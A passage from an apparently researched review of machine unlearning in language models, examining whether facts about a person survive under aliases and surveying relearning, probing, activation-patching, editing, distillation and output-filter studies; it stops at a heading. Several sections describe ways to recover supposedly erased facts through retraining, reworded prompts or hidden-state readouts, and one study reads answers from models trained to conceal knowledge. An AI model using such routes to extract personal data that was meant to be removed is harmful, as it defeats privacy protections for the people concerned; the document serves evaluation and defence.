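For famous people, the name usually reappeared in the traces. For the famous actor, Qwen wrote the name in 76.7 per cent of its traces but chose the right option only 36.6 per cent of the time. The model could still identify the person but mostly could not connect the description to another fact. Whether this counts as a leak depends on whether the request was to remove the person's identity or facts about them.

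For obscure people, the name never appeared, yet accuracy stayed between 60 and 90 per cent. The researchers infer that the model links two attributes directly without identifying anyone. That could happen if both facts come from the same short article. But a model could also pick the option that best fits the question's subject matter, as models did with pronouns and dates in the earlier versions. Testing a model that had never read about the person on the same questions would show how much such clues help. The samples may also be tiny, since 90.0, 60.0 and 62.5 per cent could come from only 10, 5 and 8 questions.

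The researchers consider this second kind of leak the greater privacy risk because a filter that looks for the person's name would miss it. The risk is real if the facts are sensitive, but in this test the questioner gives the model four options that include the correct fact, and the model only has to pick it out.

### Why a surviving answer need not mean a second store

As with aliases, a model that fails on "Pelé" but succeeds on a description may have stored the fact only once. The unlearning method may have blocked the route from the name to that record but not the route from the description.

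The model could also deduce the unlearned fact from other facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines deep unlearning as removing enough that the target fact can't be deduced from what the model retains by a given set of logical rules, and calls unlearning superficial if the target is gone but can still be deduced. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give an example from the Harry Potter books. A model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it if it still knows that Arthur is the father of both.

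They treat such a route as only as strong as its weakest fact:

C(P) = min u(t), taken over every fact t in the route P

where u(t) is the model's confidence in a fact, adjusted to match how often it is right. If the model is 0.9 confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.7 confident that he is Ginny's, the route has a confidence of 0.7. Lowering either fact far enough blocks the route, while lowering only the sibling fact leaves it open. An engineer who wants to stop the inference therefore has to remove something that nobody asked to have removed. Choi and colleagues leave open how many hops a method should unlearn, since nearly all facts connect eventually.

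If a question has few possible answers, such as one about continents, a correct answer may just be a guess. A link between two names that often appear together, such as Jack Torrance and Stephen King, is a separate piece of stored information, but it needn't contain anything about the author beyond his connection to the character.

Questions that describe a person without naming them are therefore better at showing that unlearning has failed than at showing why. They would reveal more if they asked for facts that are hard to guess or infer, such as the nickname of Pelé's father. If a model failed to give the nickname when the question named Pelé, but gave it when asked about the father of the only player to win three men's World Cups, guessing and inference would be unlikely explanations. The model would probably have stored the fact twice or have another way to reach a single stored copy.

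## Whether the fact is erased or only cut off from the name

Suppose an engineer makes a model unlearn the nickname of Pelé's father, Dondinho, using questions that all say "Pelé". The model stops giving the nickname when asked about Pelé's father but still gives it when asked about the father of Edson Arantes do Nascimento. There are three possible explanations. The model may have learned the fact separately under each name, so the method erased only the copy under "Pelé". It may hold a single copy that it could once reach from both names, and the method blocked only the route from "Pelé". Or it may work out the answer from other facts it kept, such as that a footballer called Dondinho had a son called Edson.

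Researchers have three kinds of test that go beyond the model's answers. They can read the answer out of the hidden states, insert a hidden state from one prompt into another, or briefly retrain the unlearned model on other facts and see whether the missing one returns. The explanations predict different results:

| Test | Second copy | Blocked route | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the hidden states on a "Pelé" prompt | Nickname absent at every layer | Present if the block comes after recall, absent if it comes before | Absent, unless the model makes the same inference from "Pelé" |
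| Insert the hidden state for "Edson" into a "Pelé" prompt | Nickname returns | Returns if the inserted state bypasses the block | Returns only if the state holds the nickname or lets the model finish the inference |
| Retrain briefly on unrelated facts | Stays missing under "Pelé" | Returns under "Pelé" | Stays missing, unless the retraining also lets the model make the inference |

A block before recall stops "Pelé" from leading to the stored fact, while a block after recall lets the model retrieve the nickname but keeps it out of the answer. For example, suppose a unit in the network outputs max(0, z + b), where z is 2 when the nickname is relevant and 0 otherwise. If unlearning lowers b from 0 to −3, the output is always zero, although z still distinguishes the two cases. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates this kind of suppression in a small artificial network, where restoring one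 such b partly exposed the hidden signal, but it does not claim that unlearning works this way in language models.

The insertion test can't show whether the model has a second copy or a blocked route, because the state for "Edson" should lead to the nickname in either case. A failure is more informative. If the state produces the nickname in its own prompt but not in the "Pelé" prompt, something else in the "Pelé" prompt is probably stopping it, which suggests a block after recall. A better way to count the copies would be to disable whatever supplies the nickname under "Edson" in the untouched model, then ask about "Pelé". If the answer disappears under both names, they share a copy. The single neurons that Yona and colleagues found for famous people would be natural candidates to disable.

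Inference is easiest to see when the model writes out its reasoning. In one trace from *ShadowBench*, a Qwen model that had supposedly unlearned Elon Musk received a fact about the Hyperloop, a proposed transport system. It wrote Musk's name and correctly chose the option about his company Neuralink.

### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal for facts that a model could not guess or infer. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact only if

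I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way.

Checking this directly would require training many models on different answers, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They take a set of facts that give no clues about one another, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four fifths of them (628 questions), and test it on the remaining 157. If unlearning had erased those 157 facts, retraining on the other 628 could not restore them.

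They tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They unlearned with ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. The main results include only models that kept at least 95 per cent of their accuracy on other material. The recovery rate is

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

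For facts that the model had learned in its original training, such as the years of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. Even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, retraining brought back most of the years.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much survived because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70 per cent on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean the unlearned model scored about 62 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the unlearned model would have kept about 81 per cent of the original's advantage over guessing.

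The results were very different for invented people whose years of birth the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it was below 35 per cent after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. For these two methods, accuracy after retraining was therefore also below 35 per cent, close to the 31.2 per cent that a model reached at best without having seen the birthdays. By this test, the two methods had removed nearly all of the information.

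Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easy to reverse. The number of copies may also matter, since each invented person has one name, while a real event appears in the training data in many wordings and under several names. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but it suggests that unlearning tests on invented people, including those based on TOFU, may overstate how well methods would work on real people.

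The test largely rules out inference, since the researchers chose facts that do not imply one another. But it does not show whether retraining unblocked the copy that unlearning targeted or made the model readier to answer from another copy learned in different words. The high recovery rates are evidence that the facts were still in the weights, but not that the model kept a separate record for each name.

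### When retraining fails to bring a fact back

If a block applies to only one person, retraining the model on facts about other people might not lift it. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98 per cent accuracy. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, using other people's birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the unlearned birthdays and was 82 per cent on the retained ones. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83 per cent.

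So retraining can lift a block that applies only to certain people. But Deeb and Roger built this block on purpose, and they say it is unclear how well the result applies to blocks that arise more naturally. They also expect that retraining may fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network.

The form of the retraining questions also affects how many forgotten names return. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made Llama 2 7B forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tested whether it could give an author's full name from details such as a place and date of birth. Before this test, they retrained some models on full-name questions about different authors, and others on other questions about the same ten authors. With all three unlearning methods, the full-name questions about different authors brought back more of the forgotten names.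 After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, those questions brought back names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors brought back none.

The researchers explain this by noting that unlearning had suppressed the standard phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the names themselves. Retraining on the phrase with other authors restored it, and the forgotten names came back too. In a related benchmark about Harry Potter, retraining on meaningless filler text recovered about as much as retraining on text about the books.

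The comparison between the two kinds of question is not entirely fair, though, because the questions about the same authors ran in the opposite direction from the test. One asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, while the test gave his birthplace and asked for his name. Models often fail to reverse facts they have learned, so practice on these questions might not help even if the name were still in the weights.

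If retraining on other facts about Pelé does not bring back his father's nickname, the retraining questions may have had the wrong form. A fair test would retrain on questions in the same form as the forget set, covering both Pelé and other players. It would also give the same retraining to a model that never knew the nickname. Yoon and colleagues found that the effect of unlearning lasted much longer when they paraphrased the forget set first. After 50 unlearning steps with the paraphrased questions, retraining brought back no names.

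### Reading the answer from hidden states

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. On the original measure, which rates how much familiarity with the books a model's text completions show, the unlearned model scored 77 per cent lower than the unmodified Llama 2. Lynch and colleagues then used GPT-4 to write trivia questions with two possible answers. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to pick the right answer. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on Llama 2.

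The probes probably didn't uncover hidden knowledge, because the model could answer the trivia questions itself. It did slightly better than the original model on short-answer questions, and the gap on two-choice questions was small. The method had mainly changed how the model continued stories. The two-choice questions also included both answers, so a probe only needed to find a sign of which was more plausible.

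The researchers also fine-tuned the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the books, which brought its familiarity close to that of the original Llama 2. This is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's, because the sentences can teach the model some of what it had forgotten.

Other work finds that unlearning does clear the fact from the hidden states. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tries to read the correct answers from the hidden states of models that give wrong answers. This still worked when a model had merely learned to conceal its knowledge. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, the readout was no more accurate than on questions whose answers the model had never known. The paper classes this as erasure, meaning that prompts cannot recover the fact, but acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of it.

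That result is compatible with Deeb and Roger's, although RMU left most of the facts recoverable in their experiments. The hidden states show only what the model retrieves for a given prompt. If RMU stops the prompt from triggering recall, the fact is missing from the hidden states but still in the weights. A readout that finds nothing under "Pelé" is therefore equally consistent with a second copy of the fact under "Edson" and with a block before recall. If the readout finds the nickname under "Pelé", a block after recall is much more likely, as in the middle-layer results of Wang and colleagues.

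### Moving hidden states between models

A readout can also miss information that later layers could still use. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, test for this by inserting hidden states from an unlearned model into the full model, which knows the facts. Both models process the same prompt. The researchers replace the states at the positions where the full model predicts the answer, one layer at a time, and measure how much the answer's log-probability falls. They then compare this fall with the one caused by states from a model that never learned the facts:

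erasure at a layer = fall with the unlearned model's states / fall with the never-learned model's states

They limit the result to between 0 (intact) and 1 (erased), and average it over the layers where the never-learned model's states make a noticeable difference.

In one example, the answer was "historical fiction" and the model had been unlearned with a form of refusal training. Inserting layer 11 hidden states from the never-learned model into the full model lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.838. Inserting the unlearned model's states lowered it by only 0.088, so erasure at that layer was about 0.1. The usual method, which converts hidden states directly into words, gave an erasure of 1.0. Across all layers, the insertion test gave 0.209 and the direct conversion gave 0.801. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the hidden states, so the direct conversion could no longer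 recover the answer from them, but the full model's later layers could.

The researchers used TOFU to score 150 unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, made with eight methods. Higher scores meant more forgetting, and they put the boundary between models with and without the facts at 0.77. When they compared the best-performing version from each method, only two of the eight scored above the boundary, while NPO scored 0.619 and gradient difference 0.515. One model that had learned to answer "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes/no questions but 0.025 on questions about people's names, so refusal training had hardly changed the stored names.

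The receiving model in this test can already state the fact, and its own hidden states at the person's name stay in place. Its later layers can therefore retrieve the fact from those states even if the inserted state doesn't contain it. Comparing with the never-learned model corrects for this only if that model's states interfere with the later layers about as much as the unlearned model's states do.

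*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by reversing the roles. It inserted hidden states from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on all of TOFU's fictional authors into one trained without 5 per cent of them. Alone, the second model predicted 61 per cent of the tokens in the missing answers, many of which are easy to guess. With the inserted states, it predicted all of them. This is unsurprising for states from the last layers, which almost determine the output, but the layer from which insertion worked reliably varied widely between questions. If it also varies between a person's names, a method that changes one fixed layer might stop recall under "Pelé" and miss it under "Edson".

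Kim and colleagues took their states from a model before unlearning, so their experiment shows where an answer forms but doesn't test what unlearning leaves behind. A researcher could adapt the design to test aliases by taking the state for "Edson" from the unlearned model and inserting it into a "Pelé" prompt in a model that had never learned the nickname. If the nickname appeared, it must have come from the inserted state.

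*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) argues that the only certain evidence of ignorance would be a model trained from scratch on text that provably leaves out the subject. No such model is available for a real celebrity. The paper instead uses invented people, who cannot appear in any model's training data, but they have no naturally occurring aliases.

### Whether the route from the prompt has changed

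Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked for blocked routes without opening the network. They removed one token at a time from a question and measured how much the answer depended on it:

C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without x_i, y)

Here x is the question, x_i is one of its tokens, y is the model's answer and LP is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. One question was what pay rise health workers in Scotland had accepted in 2023. Before unlearning, the answer depended heavily on tokens such as "rise" and "Scotland". Afterwards it depended less on these tokens and changed from 6.5 to 7 per cent.

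The researchers tested six methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For each question, they checked whether the model depended on largely the same tokens before and after unlearning:

| Subject of the questions | Same tokens mattered, answer still right | Same tokens mattered, answer now wrong | Forgotten answers that a changed prompt brought back |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6 | 35.4 | 51.2 |
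| Harry Potter | 49.6 | 28.2 | 30.7 |
| Hazardous knowledge | 24.3 | 18.0 | 54.4 |

All figures are percentages averaged over the six methods. The middle columns are consistent with a blocked route to the fact, but a different answer would probably depend on different tokens whatever had caused the change. The last column is better evidence. The researchers reworded the prompts to draw attention back to the tokens that had mattered before unlearning, without changing the weights, and many of the forgotten answers returned.

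Even this figure may be too high, because the researchers tried several sets of tokens for each question, which gave the model more than one chance to guess. The problem is worst for the hazardous-knowledge questions, which are multiple-choice. A model with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly would get at least one right answer in five independent attempts 76 per cent of the time.

In a more controlled experiment, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. They repeated some people's biographies ten times as often as others', in varied wordings. The training data also included questions, but none about the people to be unlearned later. The models still answered about 80 per cent of the questions about those people correctly, using facts from the biographies.

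The researchers then made the models unlearn facts such as a person's employer, using only questions. After gradient ascent, the smallest model's scores on those questions fell below 20 per cent for both frequent and rare people. When it completed biographies instead, it scored about 20 points higher for the frequent people than for the rare ones. After refusal training, biography completion scores never fell below 98 per cent for either group. With gradient ascent, the gap between question and biography scores grew as model size increased from 20 million to 210 million weights.

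The name stayed the same throughout, so a fact can survive unlearning without any alias. The models had never seen questions about these people, so they can't have learned a second copy of the fact from such questions. A likely explanation is that unlearning blocked a route that questions use and biographies don't. But a biography prompt includes other details about the person, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can attach a fact to such details instead of to the name. Those links may be why the models could still complete the biographies.

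Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency in OLMo 7B, using facts about capitals, who wrote which book, and assorted topics from Wikipedia. Facts were harder to unlearn when their subject and answer appeared near each other more often in the training data. In some cases, the model stopped giving a frequent answer but still judged it to be true with at least 99 per cent accuracy. These results don't show why frequent facts survive. A famous person's facts may survive because one copy is very strong, or because they appeared in the training data under several names.

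### What nobody has tested across aliases

Researchers have tested whether unlearning carries over to aliases by asking unlearned models questions under a second name and scoring the replies. None of the experiments that used probes, inserted states or retraining compared two names for the same person. Lynch and colleagues used the names in the Harry Potter books, Lee and colleagues gave both models the same prompt, and Deeb and Roger retrained on different facts rather than the same facts under different names. Zhang and colleagues changed the emphasis in a question but kept its wording.

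These experiments show that unlearning often leaves facts in the weights, but not how many copies of a fact a model has. The best evidence on that comes from models that had not undergone unlearning. It includes the frequency counts by Nishida and colleagues and the clusters of hidden states that Sakata and colleagues found, and it suggests that names are partly linked. Shah and colleagues analyzed the layers of an unlearned model, but they did not use a second name for Stephen King.

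An experiment like Krishnan and colleagues' could separate the explanations. Researchers could invent people with two names each and train a small model from scratch on text about them. For half of the people, the text would state every fact under both names. For the other half, it would state the facts only under the first name and link the two names in separate sentences. The researchers would then make the model unlearn the facts under the first name and ask about them under the second. If the model still answered correctly about the second group, a separate copy of the facts would be an unlikely explanation, because the text never stated those facts under the second name.

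Getting the model to use the link between the names is difficult. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, models rarely did so with the invented chatbots. The training text would probably need many varied sentences linking the names, and the test could include only people whose facts the model already knew under both names.

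## Methods for removing a fact under every name, and their costs

If an unlearned model still gives Pelé's birthplace when a question calls him Edson Arantes do Nascimento, an engineer can put more names and facts in the forget set, target the model's internal representation of the person, change how models learn facts in the first place, or train a new model on the unlearned model's outputs. Only studies of the second approach report separate results for questions that avoid the person's usual name. Every approach has drawbacks, and the most common is lost knowledge about other people.

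### Widening the forget set

The simplest remedy is to ask the forget-set questions under every name, but the engineer doesn't know what the model has learned about the person, or under which names. Ma, Feng and colleagues (*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2024) tried to get this information from the model itself. They prompted it to write questions about a person, took its most probable answer to each, and kept only the pairs that the model repeatedly confirmed. They also discarded any question that did not contain the person's name. This kept the questions on topic, but it also excluded every question that used only an alias or a description.

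They tested the method on TOFU's invented authors, for each of whom a complete list of 20 facts is available. After NPO with retain-set training, Llama 2 7B gave the right answers a probability of 3 per cent when the forget set was the complete list and 51 per cent when it was 20 questions from the model. With gradient difference, the two forget sets lowered the probability about equally, to 12 and 11 per cent, so the effect of an incomplete forget set depends on the method.

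Increasing the number of questions per author from 10 to 40 raised the overlap with the true list from 0.21 to 0.41 on a similarity scale, but the average number of rounds of prompting rose from 1 to 36. Larger forget sets also damaged the model's general ability with every method except refusal training. When Ma and colleagues kept the size at 20 questions and swapped in questions from the true list, most methods made the model forget more without this damage.

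Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, measured what happens when the forget set and the model's knowledge don't match. For each of 20 invented authors, they taught Llama 2 7B ten facts and held back five others. They then applied gradient ascent to five of the facts it knew, either alone or together with the five it had never seen. These are the average probabilities of the right answers, in per cent:

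| Facts | Before | Forget set of known facts | Forget set of known and unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the forget set | 99.5 | 31.2 | 29.2 |
| Known facts about the same authors, left out | 99.6 | 62.4 | 38.2 |
| Facts about other authors | 99.5 | 65.8 | 41.2 |

Unlearning five facts about a person made the facts left out of the forget set less probable, but only about as much as facts about unrelated authors, so the effect was not targeted. Adding the unknown facts to the forget set barely improved forgetting and lowered the score on the other authors by another 25 points. The researchers' explanation is that the gradient for a known fact overlapped little with the gradient for the facts to keep, while the gradient for a fact the model never learned overlapped a lot, so the update mostly damaged general knowledge.

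The same could happen with names. If a model has never connected a nickname with Pelé, unlearning questions that use the nickname means trying to remove something it doesn't know. Copying every alias from Wikidata into a forget set could therefore do more harm than good, and an engineer should first check which names get correct answers. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment varied the facts and not the names. The experiment also used gradient ascent without a retain set, which is unusually destructive.

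Kim and colleagues propose CONFS, a procedure for building a better-matched forget set. The model receives only a person's name and writes about that person five times. GPT-4o splits the text into triples, and the model answers follow-up questions about some of them, such as when a book came out. GPT-4o turns the results into questions and answers, and a filter removes those that the model contradicts too often when asked again. On TOFU, 54 per cent of the facts in the resulting forget sets were not among those the researchers had taught the model, compared with 68 and 91 per cent for two simpler procedures. Some of the 54 per cent may be errors that the model repeats consistently. CONFS deliberately keeps such errors because users would see them too.

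Every triple from CONFS has the name the engineer typed in as its subject, so the forget set again covers one name. The engineer could extend the method by running it once per name. This would show whether the model recognises "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" and what it says about him, but the compute needed would grow with the number of names. Adding descriptions is riskier, because training a model not to answer questions about "the only player to win three men's World Cups" may also weaken what it knows about World Cups.

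### Acting on the representation of the person

ROME computes its change from one key. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* uses many. Its method, CAE, takes facts about a person from Wikidata, turns them into prompts and paraphrases the prompts. It reads the key at the last token of the name in each prompt and keeps the most representative ones, about 70 per person. For each prompt it finds a vector δ that, when added to the hidden state, leads the model to answer that it doesn't know. It then changes the feed-forward weights by

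Δ = R K_fᵀ (K_r K_rᵀ + K_f K_fᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K_f are the keys from the prompts, the columns of R are the vectors δ, and K_r holds keys from general Wikipedia text. CAE spreads the change over several layers.

The formula gives the effect on an alias. If the alias has the key k′, the change in the layer's output is

Δk′ = a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ + … + aₙδₙ, where a = K_fᵀ (K_r K_rᵀ + K_f K_fᵀ)⁻¹ k′

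Each a has the same role as r in ROME. Suppose there are two prompts, each with a = 0.2. If δ₁ is (3, 4) and δ₂ is (3, −4), both have length 5, but the alias receives only (1.2, 0) because the second entries cancel. If both vectors were (5, 0), the alias would receive (2, 0). CAE penalises differences between the edited hidden states for different prompts, which makes the vectors more alike. The penalty was meant to make the change consistent across paraphrases, but by this formula it should also help with aliases.

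The researchers tested CAE on RWKU, a benchmark of famous people, and reported the results by type of question. One type, synonym manipulation, avoids stating the person's name explicitly. Another, the reverse query, has the person as its answer. The figures are scores out of 100, and lower means more forgetting:

| Model and question type | Untouched | MEMIT | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, simple question | 71.8 | 15.9 | 9.2 |
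| Llama 3 8B, synonym manipulation | 59.0 | 24.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, reverse query | 88.0 | 47.5 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple question | 72.5 | 16.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, synonym manipulation | 85.6 | 39.4 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reverse query | 93.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |

With CAE, Llama 3.1 forgot less on questions that don't state the name than on simple ones, but Llama 3 forgot slightly more, so the paper's conclusion that CAE does worse without the name holds only for Llama 3.1. Both models leaked most on reverse queries, as might happen if models store the step from a fact to a person separately. CAE beat MEMIT on all three types of question. It runs on a single 40-gigabyte GPU, whereas fully fine-tuning a model of this size takes two 80-gigabyte GPUs.

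Removing the facts this way also reduced the models' knowledge of related subjects. Across 100 people, Llama 3's score on neighbouring facts fell from 90.7 to 72.2, and Llama 3.1's fell from 79.7 to 64.7. In a comparison on ten of the people, Llama 3's score fell from 87.6 to 53.5.

ERUF, the method in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, looks for the person in the network's activity instead of computing keys. It runs the model on prompts about one person and on prompts about others, and takes the difference between the average activities, after standardising them, as that person's signature. A temporary module then splits a hidden state into a part along the signature and a part at right angles to it, and dampens only the first. It does so through a gate whose opening is

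σ(1.6 (z − 3))

where z is how many standard deviations the hidden state's match with the signature lies above normal. At z = 5 the gate is 96 per cent open, and at z = 1 it is 4 per cent open. Finally, ERUF trains a small set of additional weights to reproduce the dampened behaviour without the module.

ERUF finds the signature using only prompts that contain the person's usual name, so an alias would trigger the gate only if it produced much the same activity. This must often have happened for the 11 music acts in the test, since ERUF sharply reduced recovery through aliases. These acts are so famous that the model probably links their nicknames to them strongly. For a little-known person, the activity from a birth name might reach only z = 1 and pass through the gate almost unchanged.

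The alias test used only Llama 3.1 8B, and other models responded differently to ERUF. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights and a Qwen model with 8 billion, the target's name almost vanished from the replies. But the probability of words associated with the target at the start of a reply rose to about 3 times its original level in the Llama model and 11 times in the Qwen model. Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights did not have this problem. An ERUF run on Llama 3.1 8B took about 15 hours on one GPU. Scores on six of eight general benchmarks changed by about half a point or less, but scores on a reading test and a social reasoning test fell by about 4 points each.

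### Changing how models learn the facts

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether the wording of training text affects how easily a model can later forget it. They fine-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion weights on facts about invented people. Some versions of the text gave a fact in one wording ("Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father"), and others gave it in three, including "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". They then applied gradient ascent or task vectors at increasing strengths and compared how much of the other facts the models kept as they lost the targeted ones.

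Facts that the model had learned in three wordings were harder to unlearn than facts it had learned in one. Unlearning was easier when the facts to keep had several wordings, presumably because the model had learned them more firmly. When all the facts had several wordings, the second effect outweighed the first, and the overall trade-off improved.

Removing one fact was also much harder when the training text mixed it into the same passage as facts to keep. It was easier when each fact had its own sentence, and removing everything in a passage at once was easier still.

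A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records could write each fact in several ways and give each customer a separate passage, so that a later request to remove one customer would match one passage of the training text. Wu and colleagues varied the wording but always kept the name. If a second name acts like another wording, a fact stated under both names would be harder to remove, though stating everyone's facts this way might still improve the overall trade-off. The approach can't help with facts that a model has already learned from the web, and the researchers did not test models trained from scratch.

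### Training a new model on the unlearned model's outputs

Brief retraining can bring back facts that a model seemed to have forgotten. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that this can happen even when the model's outputs match those of a model that never learned the material. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English only. They then trained the first model until its outputs were practically identical to the oracle's. When they trained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster, so its weights had kept something that did not show in its outputs. A model that started from random weights and learned to copy the oracle's outputs then learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

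An oracle is rarely available, so the researchers next replaced it with a model that had unlearned Korean by a standard method. They trained a new model to copy its outputs on ordinary text, a process called distillation. With all three unlearning methods they tried, the new model resisted relearning better than the unlearned one. This was also true when the model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The gain was smaller when the unlearned model was poor. After RMU, for example, it got only 62 per cent of addition and subtraction problems right, against 80 per cent after a better method.

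Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

where N is random noise, β is its scale, and α sets the extent of the damage, from none at 0 to a complete replacement by noise at 1. Distillation then repairs the damaged model. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

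Distilling a model after unlearning is far too expensive for one person's removal request, but many companies already distil large models into smaller ones to save money. They could process a batch of removal requests before distilling, which would make the unlearning more robust at almost no extra cost.

Lee and colleagues removed whole skills and did not test facts about people. In distillation, the new model learns to predict whatever the unlearned model predicts after each stretch of text. If the unlearned model still predicts "Três Corações" after "Edson Arantes do Nascimento was born in", the new model will learn to predict it too. It may then recover the fact under "Pelé" if it also learns that the two names belong to one man. Distillation can make a block permanent, but only if the unlearned model no longer produces the fact under any name.

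### When removal reaches too far

Every method that extends forgetting from one name to another risks making the model forget facts about other people, as ERUF did with musicians who were not targets.

The CAE paper also reports removing five people one after another to check that the earlier ones stayed forgotten. They did, but some removals also lowered the model's scores on people who had not yet been removed. Removing Bruce Lee lowered the score on Jackie Chan from 79 to 57, and removing Jackie Chan then lowered the score on the next person, listed only as "Warren", from 76 to 26. The effect on Jackie Chan is easy to understand, since both men are known as martial arts film stars, but the paper does not explain the larger drop. Because the paper tested only one sequence, the larger drop could be specific to that order.

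The neighbour tests don't check for damage to answers about other people who share the target's name. For example, a method that mainly changes how the model processes the token "Pelé" may harm its answers about other footballers who have used the name.

Filters that block a name have this problem in its simplest form. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. *TechCrunch* reported that several other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. Both had complained that ChatGPT made false accusations against them. One David Mayer, a theatre historian, had trouble travelling for years because a wanted man had used his name as an alias.

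OpenAI's filter blocked the string "David Mayer" without removing anything from the model, so it affected everyone with that name, including any David Mayer a user mentioned in passing. It would not have stopped a reply that described one of them without the name. Hiding only one David Mayer would have required a system with enough information about him to tell him apart from the others.

### Controlling outputs instead of erasing facts

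Some researchers think the field should stop trying to erase facts. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that people care about what a model produces, not about which data shaped its weights. They have three objections to the usual standard, which requires a model close to one trained without the data.

- Similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour. Flipping the signs of some weights in five image classifiers, a change of at most 2 per cent by size, lowered their accuracy by 12 to 82 percentage points.
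- A company could forge the proof. An earlier result shows that it can present a training history in which the person's data played no part, even though the same history could have come from using that data.
- A model that never saw the data can still produce the unwanted output. An image generator trained on openly licensed pictures drew SpongeBob SquarePants.

The third objection matters most for facts about people, because a model retrained without a few pages about Pelé would still be able to state where he was born.

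Their alternative is a statistical guarantee on answers. Let a = 1 if an answer passes a chosen test, such as being correct, and a = 0 if it fails. Unlearning succeeds if

P_retain(a = 1) ≥ 1 − α and P_forget(a = 0) ≥ β

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, the model must still answer at least 95 per cent of ordinary questions correctly and fail on at least 95 per cent of the questions it should no longer answer. An engineer can check both conditions on a sample of questions, without retraining a model for comparison.

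One objection to filtering is that a filter must list every name, including birth names, nicknames, misspellings and other scripts, and could never cover all descriptions. The operator would also have to keep a register of the people who asked to be forgotten. Alkhatib and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by distinguishing output control from filtering. Their definition of output control allows any means of meeting the two conditions, including changes to the weights.

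But the guarantee still depends on which names the questions use, because P_forget is a probability over some collection of questions. Suppose 95 per cent of the questions in the sample say "Pelé" and 5 per cent say "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". A model that never answers the first kind and always answers the second meets the condition with β = 0.95. The guarantee would be accurate for that mix of questions but would give no protection against someone who asks using his birth name. The paper acknowledges that such guarantees can fail when people deliberately probe the forgotten material, and points to statistical methods for data that shifts. Those methods still need some information about how the new questions differ from the old.

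One solution is to require the guarantee separately for each name, but this takes many test questions. To be 95 per cent confident that a name leaks on fewer than 5 per cent of questions, an engineer needs 59 independent questions without a leak, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Ten names would need 590. Few people have that many facts about them in a model, and rewordings of one question are not independent.

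Output control also depends on the company keeping the model's weights private, because anyone who has them can remove a filter or retrain the model. Data-protection law also poses a problem, because it mainly governs how personal data is used, not only what a system reveals. Alkhatib and colleagues accept this and want research on protecting the weights to continue alongside output control. Their guarantee is a reasonable minimum for a hosted chatbot if it covers the names people would try. Lasting protection for a downloadable model requires removing the fact from the weights.

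### A test protocol

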